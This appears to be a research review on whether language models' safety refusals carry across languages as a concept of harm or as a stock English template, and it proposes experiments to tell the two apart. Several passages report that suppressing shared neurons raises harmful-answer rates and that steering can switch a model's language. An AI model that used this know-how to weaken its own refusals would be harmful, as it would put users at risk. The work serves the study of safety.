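Models may also switch into English more easily than they switch back. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) shifted the activations of a model that describes images towards English by about 0.3% of their size. Every Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese answer changed to English, and the descriptions remained partly useful. No shift in the other direction restored both the original language and the original quality. A similar imbalance could help explain why the 8B Llama model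 so often stopped answering in the user's language after refusal training, but nobody has tested this.

### English reasoning and answers in other languages

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, tested whether a reasoning model's English safety training also protects speakers of other languages, such as Nepali, when the model first considers their requests in English. For harmful requests in six languages, they replaced the reasoning of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B with the reasoning the models had written for the English versions. The average rate of harmful answers barely changed, from 16.1% to 16.0% for Qwen3 and from 8.4% to 8.0% for Gemma.

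The reasoning therefore doesn't seem to cause most of the gap between languages. Qwen3 reasoned safely but still gave a harmful answer to 6.7% of the Nepali requests in one test set, compared with 0.2% of the English ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning has less influence on answers in lower-resource languages. But Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 27.6% of those Nepali requests in total. If both Nepali figures come from the same answers, only about a quarter of the harmful answers followed safe reasoning.

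Some of the remaining failures could come from misreading the request. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English, but sometimes make mistakes when they translate a question into English first.

The reasoning does affect how a model answers individual requests, at least in English. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, had four models write up to five chains of reasoning per request and five answers per chain. Answers based on the same chain were much more alike than answers based on different chains. For gpt-oss-20B, the chain almost completely determined whether the model refused. This is compatible with the Nepali results, because swapping the reasoning could change many individual answers without changing the average. The link between reasoning and answer may also be weaker in other languages.

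In one smaller model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning could lead to different outcomes, one to refusal and the other to compliance. So a refusal can also depend on surface wording in the reasoning, which researchers would miss if they studied only final answers. In gpt-oss-20B, the outcome usually emerged more gradually. In one example, the model identified the kind of wrongdoing and the policy against it in its reasoning before refusing. Its stock final sentence may therefore follow from a judgment quite specific to the request.

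A model's internal refusal signal can also weaken just before the model answers. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a sharp drop over the last few tokens of reasoning in models with poor safety results. The reasoning version of Qwen3 showed little or no drop, so this is unlikely to explain its failures in Nepali.

### Why safety training mostly changes the opening words

Models that answer directly have to start refusing with their first words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests. They then compared the predictions of chat models with those of their base models, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. The predictions differed most in the first few tokens and much less later.

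They also showed that a refusal opening can sharply reduce harmful answers from models without any safety training. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma 7B base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal.

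Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, use this to explain why training concentrates on the opening. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for each token is

−log p,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Training raises that token's score with a strength of 1 − p. Suppose the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.01 at the start of an answer. The push is 0.99. If it later gives "that" a probability of 0.95 after "I can't help with", the push is only 0.05. The model has little left to learn about the end of the sentence.

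Real refusals are less predictable than this. Lyu and colleagues found that probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens of a refusal, but they count values around 0.5 as high. At that level, later tokens still get about half the maximum push. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a further reason: the first tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive more of the training signal.

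This helps explain how a small change could produce a complete English refusal to a German request. English safety training may only need to make an English opening word such as "I'm" more likely, because the model will usually continue in English once it has written one. The same mechanism could produce a good German refusal. If the model starts with "Leider" ("unfortunately"), its general knowledge of German can supply the rest, including an explanation that fits the request. A fluent, specific refusal in German therefore doesn't prove that safety training taught the model anything about German refusals.

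The concentration on opening words also doesn't show whether meaning or a surface trigger makes the model choose a refusal opening. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, similarly cautions that such results don't show that training affects only style.

Safety training can change more than the start of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100 of harmful answers, this made the harmful text less likely by a margin 2.7 times as large as with standard preference training. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, also found changes that lasted throughout the answer.

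A model may keep detecting harm later in an answer even if training mainly changed how its answers begin. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a strong harm signal well into an answer, but the signal was clearest when the researchers inserted the markers that normally begin an assistant's turn. The model may therefore recognise harm throughout the answer but be ready to refuse only at the start.

### Components that languages share

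*Who Bridges Safety?* (August 2026) looks for the parts of a model that support refusals in several languages. Miao, Qiu and colleagues measured how much individual neurons, the small units inside each layer, contributed to writing refusals of 802 harmful requests and to writing 1,000 ordinary answers. They kept the neurons that mattered mainly for refusals, then linked those in neighbouring layers that tended to be active together or to influence one another. They call the result a safety pathway, and the links that English shares with another language a shared pathway.

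Replacing the activity of neurons in the shared pathways with its average on harmless requests made harmful answers more common. Doing the same to an equal number of random connections had little effect.

Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, ran a similar test but chose the neurons by comparing the model's activity while it processed harmful and harmless requests, without using any refusals. They selected neurons separately in each language and kept only those selected in every language. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on MultiJail in both studies.

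| Study | Model | Unmodified | Random components suppressed | Shared components suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Bridges Safety?* | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 41.1 | 53.7 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 43.9 | 44.1 | 79.0 |
| *Safety Kernel* | Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5 | 24.2 | 71.6 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 16.4 | 17.6 | 69.1 |

Both studies show that some components matter for refusing in several languages, though their starting rates are not comparable because the studies cover different languages. In Xie and colleagues' study, these components made up only about 0.1% of the neurons examined.

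The neurons identified in the two studies may not have the same function. The method in *Who Bridges Safety?* can't distinguish neurons that recognize harm from neurons that help word a refusal, because every harmful request came with a refusal and every harmless one with an ordinary answer. A neuron that only helped to write "I'm sorry, but" would score highly. Suppressing it could also make harmful answers more common, since the model would be less likely to begin a refusal. The method in *Safety Kernel* avoids this problem, although the neurons it identifies may still respond to alarming words.

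Miao and colleagues also trained models on translated English requests and refusals, changing only the parameters linked to the English pathway. When they left one language out of the training data, harmful answers in that language still fell. For Gemma 2 9B, the average rate of harmful answers on MultiJail across five left-out languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Afrikaans improved least, from 4.4% to 2.9%, and Bengali still had the highest rate, at 7.3%.

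Training on English alone helped Gemma, but Qwen3 8B's rate on MultiJail rose from 15.2% to 23.4%. That increase is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives a starting rate of 28.1%, apparently for a slightly different set of languages. The labels are also less reliable outside English. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, agreed with a second classifier on 97% of English answers but only 65% of Swahili ones.

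### Whether over-refusal scores can rule out refusal style

Miao and colleagues say their pathways are "not merely refusal-style or policy-template components". Their evidence is that the trained models rarely refused harmless requests. The table gives refusal rates (%) on XSTest, whose harmless requests sound harmful, and on MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test.

| Model | XSTest: before | XSTest: after | MMMLU: before | MMMLU: after |
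|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 4.0 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.6 | 5.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

These over-refusal scores can't support the claim about style, because they measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, not how it words its refusals. A model that answered every harmless request would score zero even if all its refusals were the same English sentence. The low scores are evidence against the explanation that the training made the models refuse more of everything.

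Even that evidence is limited. On XSTest's 250 harmless requests, Qwen3's refusals rose from 4 to 14, while Gemma's fell from 2 to 1. XSTest was written in English, and Miao and colleagues don't mention translating it. Models can refuse harmless requests much more often in other languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two open models on translations of XSTest, and one model's over-refusal rate rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in 11 other languages. MMMLU does cover other languages, but few exam questions sound dangerous enough to cause a mistaken refusal.

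Miao and colleagues print three refusals that are more relevant to style. Their model gave them after training, one each in Afrikaans, Swahili and Korean. Each was in the user's language and named what the user had asked for, so the model wasn't repeating one fixed English sentence. But all three begin by saying that the model can't do something, then repeat the request almost word for word. A model could learn this as a template with a blank for the request, and three examples are too few to tell whether this one did.

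## Experiments that separate the two explanations

The three refusals in *Who Bridges Safety?* fit concept transfer and template transfer equally well, and so do most of the other results. Four experiments could separate the two explanations, which predict different results in each. Some published studies include parts of these experiments, but none appears to include a complete one with harmful requests in several languages.

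All four experiments use matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. For example, one request is for a bank email that asks customers to send their passwords, and the other is for a bank email that tells customers never to send them. The main measure is the refusal gap, the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses minus the percentage of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything has a gap of 0, and a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones has a gap of 100 points. Coders also record the language, wording and stated reason of every refusal.

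| Experiment | Prediction of concept transfer | Prediction of template transfer | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the request's language and the answer's language separately | The gap stays about the same when the model may not answer in English. | The gap shrinks when the model may not answer in English, or the model refuses in English anyway. | Any added instruction can change refusals. |
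| Train English refusals that contain an arbitrary phrase | A gap opens in other languages. | The phrase appears in other languages, in English or in translation. | The model may learn to refuse everything. |
| Train on one kind of harm in one language | A gap opens for that kind of harm in other languages, even with hard negatives. | The model repeats the trained sentence elsewhere, whatever the harm and perhaps for harmless twins too. | Models may refuse all kinds of harm through one mechanism. |
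| Compare refusals in English and in the user's language inside the model | Adding a harm direction produces refusals in the user's language. | Adding a harm direction brings the English sentence with it. | A harm direction can also carry wording. |

### Varying the language of the request and of the answer

The simplest version uses 400 matched pairs in English and German, with instructions to answer in one language or the other, which gives four combinations of request and answer language. Suppose the gap is 90 points when both the request and the answer are in English. If the model responds to meaning, the gap should stay near 90 when it answers the same requests in German. If refusing depends on an English sentence, the gap should shrink when the model answers in German, whether the request is in English or German.

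Some models will probably refuse in English even when told to write in German, and gpt-oss-20B seems likely to be one of them. These answers still count as refusals, and they would be strong evidence that the wording of refusals carries over between languages as stock phrases.

A model that has memorised a German refusal sentence would show no drop, just like a model that composes each refusal. The test is therefore most informative in a language that the model writes well but never saw refusals in. Researchers can check whether a model saw refusals in a language only if its training data is published, as it is for Olmo and Apertus.

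The main confound is the instruction itself, because details unrelated to harm can change refusals a great deal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added a prefix mentioning a supreme court to requests from a test set for over-refusal. For requests about violence, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals rose from 15% to 40% in French and from 13% to 54% in German. The language of the instructions also matters. When Nawal and colleagues translated only the system prompt and the description of the web tool, the share of harmful requests for which four commercial models fetched the page rose by 6 to 12 percentage points. Every request, including those that ask for an answer in English, should therefore come with an instruction about the answer's language, and these instructions should all be in the same language and of similar length.

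Another difficulty is that a model may decide to refuse but be unable to write the refusal. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) used the same kind of comparison to study factual knowledge, asking questions in one language and telling the model to answer in the language of its fine-tuning. Accuracy rose considerably, which suggests that the model could often find the information but not express it in the language of the question. Refusals of Yoruba requests might rise for the same reason when the model may answer in English, and that would look like dependence on an English sentence. If the model's answers to harmless Yoruba requests also improve when it may use English, its problem is probably writing Yoruba in general.

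Nawal and colleagues ran half of this experiment by keeping the request in English and changing only the answer's language. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TuBA*, made a similar comparison with refusals unrelated to harm. They trained GPT-4o to refuse ordinary French or Chinese requests that contained an arbitrary cue, then asked for answers in 26 languages. The model still refused at least 98% of the time in every language except Yoruba, where the rate was 95.7% after French training and 88.7% after Chinese training. A learned refusal therefore need not depend on the words used to train it. But GPT-4o could already refuse in many languages, so the training only had to add a new trigger for refusing.

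A finer version of the experiment translates only part of each request. If an alarming English word sets off the refusal, translating that word should reduce refusals more than translating the rest of the sentence. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared partly translated versions of 190 harmful requests. None of the main comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests, though one exploratory comparison did, for Mistral in Spanish. With only 190 requests, the study could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points, so the null results aren't good evidence that it doesn't matter which words stay in English.

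### Training English refusals with an arbitrary phrase

A model that refuses in German with "Es tut mir leid" may be translating a sentence from its English safety training, or it may have learned the phrase from German text. To distinguish between these sources, researchers could add an arbitrary phrase, such as "so the green gate stays shut", to every English refusal in the training data. This phrase has nothing to do with harm, rarely occurs in refusals and is easy to translate. If the model's German refusals then mention a "grünes Tor", that wording must come from the English training.

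The experiment should start from a base model, so that there is no earlier refusal training to revive. Kim and Kim did this in English when they separated the stock sentence from the explanation. A base model's training data probably includes some chatbot refusals from the web, so researchers need to measure how often the model refuses before they train it to refuse.

The training data would have three parts:

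- harmful English requests, each with a refusal that contains the phrase and a reason specific to the request
- the harmless English twins, with helpful answers
- ordinary harmless instructions in the test languages, so that the model learns to answer in the user's language

The third part could reduce transfer by teaching the model that German requests always get help. Leaving one or two test languages out of that part would show whether this happens.

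After training, researchers test the model on matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests in languages that had no refusals in the training data, such as German. They sort the refusals by whether they contain the English stock phrase, a translation of it, or neither. The phrase in either form is evidence that the template carried over. If the model refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones, that is evidence that the decision to refuse carried over, whatever the wording. To test whether the phrase affects that decision, researchers can train a second model on the same refusals with the phrase removed. If the difference between the two refusal rates in German is the same for both models, the phrase probably doesn't affect the decision.

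The main danger is that the model learns to refuse everything. In an extreme case from *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a chat model trained on a single fixed refusal gave the same reply to all 520 harmful test requests and all 200 harmless ones. Before the training, it had refused only 3% of the harmless ones. The retrained model would have looked perfectly safe if tested only on harmful requests, so the harmless twins are essential in both training and testing.

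The position of the phrase probably matters too. In Kim and Kim's experiments, Llama's over-refusal rate on XSTest was 61% when the stock sentence came first, 42% when it came in the middle and 40% when it came last. Safety training tends to change the opening words of an answer most, so an English phrase at the start might lead the model to write the rest in English. Placing the phrase at the end is safer for the main experiment, and a separate run with the phrase at the start would test whether it has this effect.

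*Refusal Tokens* (2024) trained models to begin refusals with one special marker and helpful answers with another. The refusal marker then made a refusal very likely, though not certain. This is only a partial precedent because the marker has no translation, so the experiment can't distinguish a copied phrase from a translated one.

He and colleagues came closer to separating the two explanations using BLOOM, a multilingual base model. They trained it in one or two languages to give a particular kind of answer whenever a request contained an arbitrary cue, then tested it with the translated cue in other languages. After training in Portuguese and Vietnamese, the model repeated a fixed English sentence in an average of 71.3% of answers across 12 languages, and in over 98% in several. This is clear evidence that a stock phrase can carry over, even between languages that don't use it.

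Refusals also carried over between languages. Versions of BLOOM trained in Spanish and Indonesian to refuse in English did so for more than 80% of requests with the cue in six other languages. Versions trained to refuse in the language of the request did so more than 85% of the time in four other languages. Transfer was weakest in languages missing from BLOOM's pretraining data, such as German and Thai.

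These results show that a base model can learn to refuse in one language and then refuse prompts in another, replying in either English or the local language. They don't show whether this also happens when the model refuses because a request is harmful. He and colleagues also translated the answers into English before scoring the refusals, so the scores don't show whether a refusal in the local language was newly worded or a translated stock sentence.

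### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers run the green gate experiment and test the model on 400 matched pairs in German. Their starting point is the same base model trained only on harmless instructions. The numbers in this example are invented.

| German test | Before refusal training | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 40 of 400 (10%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
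| Harmless twins refused | 8 of 400 (2%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |
| Refusal gap | 8 points | 70 points |

Of the 304 refusals of harmful requests after training, 38 contain the phrase in English, 190 contain a German translation and 76 contain neither. The share with the phrase in either language is therefore (38 + 190) / 304 = 75%.

This result supports transfer of both the concept and the stock phrase. The model refuses most of the harmful German requests and few of their harmless twins, so it must detect some difference between them. It also says in German that a green gate stays shut, which it can only have learned from the English refusals. The table compares this result with three other possible ones, and its last column covers refusals of harmful requests.

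| Invented result | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Gap | Refusals with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of transfer | 76% | 6% | 70 points | 75% |
| Concept transfer only | 76% | 6% | 70 points | 0% |
| Template transfer only | 76% | 74% | 2 points | 98% |
| Neither | 12% | 3% | 9 points | 0% |

The first two models refuse the same number of requests, so we could not distinguish them by counting refusals alone. We could not distinguish the first three if we tested only harmful requests.

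To compare languages with different starting points, researchers can apply the ceiling correction that Ivanova used for compliance. Suppose English refusals of harmful requests rise from 30% to 96%, a gain of 66 points, the same as the German rise from 10% to 76%. The corrected gain is (0.96 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.94 for English and (0.76 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.73 for German. This means training closed 94% of the gap to full refusal in English and 73% in German.

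The sampling error depends on the pairs in which the model treats the two requests differently. Suppose the model refuses only the harmful request in 284 pairs, only the harmless one in 4, both in 20 and neither in 92. With b = 284, c = 4 and n = 400, the gap is (b − c) / n = 70%, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(288 − 196) / 400 = 0.024.

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, or from 65 to 75 points. For the share of refusals that contain the phrase, which is 75%, the interval is about 70% to 80%. With 400 pairs, sampling error is far too small for one result in the table to be mistaken for another.

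But this calculation assumes the pairs are independent. If they came from 80 templates, each filled with five different phrases, the model would probably treat pairs from the same template alike. With a correlation of 0.5 within templates, the error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7, and the interval would widen to between 62 and 78 points.

Differences between training runs could matter much more. Suppose two more runs with different random seeds give gaps of 58 and 79 points. The average is then 69, but with only three runs its 95% interval extends about 26 points either side. The researchers could be confident that refusals carry over to German, but not that they carry over better to German than to, say, Czech, where the average might be 55. Testing another thousand pairs on one model would do little to narrow that interval.

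### Training on one kind of harm

Even a large gap in German does not show how general the learned concept is. The model may have learned to recognise harm in general, or only the kinds of harm in its training data. To find out, researchers could train a base model in English to refuse requests for help with fraud and to answer their harmless twins. The data would contain no other harmful requests, because nobody needs to teach the model to answer them. They would then measure the gap for fraud and for other harms, such as weapons, in English and in Yoruba.

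| Result | Probable explanation |
|---|---|
| Gap for fraud in English only | The model learned English words, or it understands Yoruba too badly. |
| Gap for fraud in both languages, none for weapons | A concept of fraud carried over. |
| Gap for both harms in both languages | A general concept of harm carried over. |
| Gap for both harms in English only | The model learned something general about harm, but it did not carry over. |

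The wording of the refusals is another clue. If the model refuses a weapons request in Yoruba by warning about bank fraud, its explanation has become a stock phrase, even if it was right to refuse.

The choice of harmless requests matters a lot in this experiment, because easy ones can hide how much a model relies on alarming words. Native speakers should write the hard negatives, which are harmless requests that sound dangerous, using ordinary expressions from their own language. They should also avoid borderline requests. Neuwinger and colleagues measure over-refusal only on harmless requests that a model can answer fully, excluding those where a good answer still has to leave something out.

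The MSafeTemp dataset already has pairs in 60 languages that researchers could sort by harm, but its labels would limit the result. Human raters agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. If a model refused the "harmful" requests whose labels the raters agreed with and the "harmless" requests whose labels they did not, its refusal rates would be 91% and 35%, a gap of only 56 points. Researchers could also check the pairs with very simple classifiers. Balani and Panda found that request length alone separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.688 in their easy test and 0.534 in their hard one. If length or single words separate the Yoruba pairs much better than chance, the pairs need rewriting.

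The main confound is that models may refuse different harms through one mechanism, so a gap for weapons after training on fraud wouldn't prove that the model had learned a general concept from the fraud examples. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) concludes that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. The study applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that explain many results, to several models' answers on the MultiJail test set. The strongest factor was more than seven times as large as the next. On another test set, XSafety, it was about three times as large, which the study treats as borderline.

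This evidence is weaker than it sounds because developers who train a model to refuse weapons requests usually train it to refuse fraud as well. Models with thorough safety training would then refuse more of everything, and one factor would explain most of the variation between models even if each model handled every harm separately. Training a model to refuse only one harm would avoid this problem, at least if the researchers start from a base model.

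There is also evidence that models have signals specific to one category of harm. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) computed a harm direction for each category and removed the part it shared with general harm. What remained could still cause refusals in some models, and it strengthened the general harm signal in later layers. A model trained only on fraud could therefore detect fraud first and then use the general mechanism.

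He et al. tested something similar with a harmless topic. They trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in French to refuse requests about sports, and both models then refused almost all such requests in the other languages tested. No single sentence marked the topic, so the models must have recognised something about the content, but this could have been typical sports words. The success rate also counts only requests about sports, so it doesn't measure how the models responded to requests that merely resemble them.

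### Comparing English and local refusals inside the model

The fourth experiment looks for separate directions for harm and for the wording of a refusal. Researchers give a model harmful German requests and matched harmless ones, each followed by an instruction to answer in English or in German. They can compute a harm direction from the model's activations at the end of the request, which can't yet depend on the language instruction because the model processes text from left to right.

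They compute the wording direction at the end of the whole input, just before the answer. Let H be the average activation there when the model is about to refuse harmful requests, and B the average when it is about to answer the harmless twins. Subscripts give the language of the answer. The obvious choice, H(German) − H(English), mostly reflects the difference between writing German and writing English. Subtracting the same difference for harmless answers removes this general part:

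refusal wording = [H(German) − H(English)] − [B(German) − B(English)].

For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, with H(German) = (8, 7), H(English) = (8, 1), B(German) = (2, 4) and B(English) = (2, 0). Between the two languages, the refusals (H) differ by (0, 6) and the harmless answers (B) by (0, 4). Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves (0, 2), the only part specific to the wording of refusals. If nothing remains after the subtraction, the model probably chooses the language of its refusals as it does for any other answer.

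Researchers then add each direction while the model answers new requests, and record whether it refuses and in which language. They need German requests, both harmless ones and harmful ones that the model normally answers. If harm and wording are separate, adding the harm direction should produce refusals in German, and moving the activations towards English wording should change the language of existing refusals but not their number. Under template transfer, adding the harm direction should also make the model use the stock English sentence. Adding random directions of the same size would show how much of any effect comes from general disruption.

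A quick measure would compare the probabilities of refusal openers that Wang and colleagues collected, such as "Ich" in German and "I" in English, before the model writes anything. It wouldn't work for Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba, where the typical opener is also "I".

Upadhyaya and Sikdar ran part of this experiment. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into simpler features, and selected the five features that best predicted harmful or harmless answers in each language. In one test, they suppressed the features for harmless answers in Vietnamese and replaced the features for harmful answers with the corresponding Chinese ones. They recorded the share of lines that were still in Vietnamese.

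| Model | Similarity of the Vietnamese and Chinese features | Change in the share of Vietnamese lines | Fully fluent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | −0.4 points | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 | −5.1 points | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | −61.3 points | 64% |

Harmful answers fell by only 2 to 6 points in the three models, but the effect on language ranged from almost nothing to a nearly complete switch. An intervention meant to affect safety can therefore also change the language. When the researchers used only safety features at right angles to the language features, the answers stayed in Vietnamese. Harmful answers then fell by 12.4% of their original rate instead of 20.4%, so more than half of the safety effect did not depend on changing the language.

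These results don't yet separate a concept of harm from a stock phrase. The features predict harmful answers, not harmful requests, so they may have more to do with complying than with recognising harm. Inserting Chinese features could also be expected to make Chinese more likely. The study counts harmful answers but not refusals, so some of the improvement, especially in Qwen, may come from broken text.

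The main confound is that a harm direction can also affect wording, as Khindkar and Povarova found in English. In another test, they strengthened features associated with harmful requests while Gemma 2 9B responded to 50 harmless questions. The model refused 8 of them, and one refusal described learning Spanish as "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Random features at the same strength caused no refusals in 150 attempts. A refusal that mentions harm therefore doesn't prove that the model detected harm in the request.

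The reverse effect was much weaker. Adding a direction taken from questions about the model itself to harmful requests raised the rate of phrases such as "as a language model" only from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens. Some kinds of refusal therefore seem easier to separate from their wording than others. To control for wording, the German experiment should remove the wording direction from the harm direction and test whether what remains still causes refusals. The nearly perpendicular directions in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* suggest that this could work in at least some models.

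### Controls

The four experiments need many of the same controls:

- A comprehension check. The model summarises each request in English, and researchers analyse the requests that it understood separately. This can use up a lot of data. In the worst of four lower-resource languages, the small models that Nawal and colleagues tested identified the goal of only 10% of requests. That would leave 40 of 400 pairs, and the error in the worked example would grow from 5 points to about 15.

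- Language consistency on harmless requests. If a model answers 40% of harmless German requests in English, the same share of English refusals says nothing about refusing. The 8B model that Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained shows why this matters, because its choice of language seemed to change in general.

- A review of the translations by native speakers, who should check that harmful requests are still harmful and that their twins are still harmless. Nawal and colleagues could not find suitable native speakers and used automatic judges. When they kept only the Igbo requests that passed the strictest check, the difference from English in how often models fetched the page fell from 27.5 points to 23.3. Bad translations therefore seem to explain only a small part of that difference.

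- Human coders who don't know which model or training run produced an answer. At least two native speakers should code each language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) notes that the form of refusals varies between languages and cultures, and that its own observations in Farsi came from a single evaluator. Coders should also read some answers that the automatic method did not label as refusals. The researchers behind *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* did this for Apertus in German and confirmed that the model really had complied.

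- A training run with harmless data only. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained 138 models on harmless data, and in 84 of them compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points.

- Several model families and training seeds. The same study used three seeds for most of its models and two judges from different model families. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that harmfulness varied even among five models trained in nearly the same way. Three seeds are enough to reveal large differences between runs, but comparing languages closely would probably take more.

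- The same room to answer in every language. Many languages need more tokens than English for the same text, so a fixed limit cuts off more of their answers. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* found this with a limit of 768 tokens. Truncation makes answers look less harmful but has little effect on refusal counts, because models usually refuse in the first sentences. It could, however, cut off an arbitrary phrase at the end of a refusal, which would make template transfer look rarer in languages such as Amharic.
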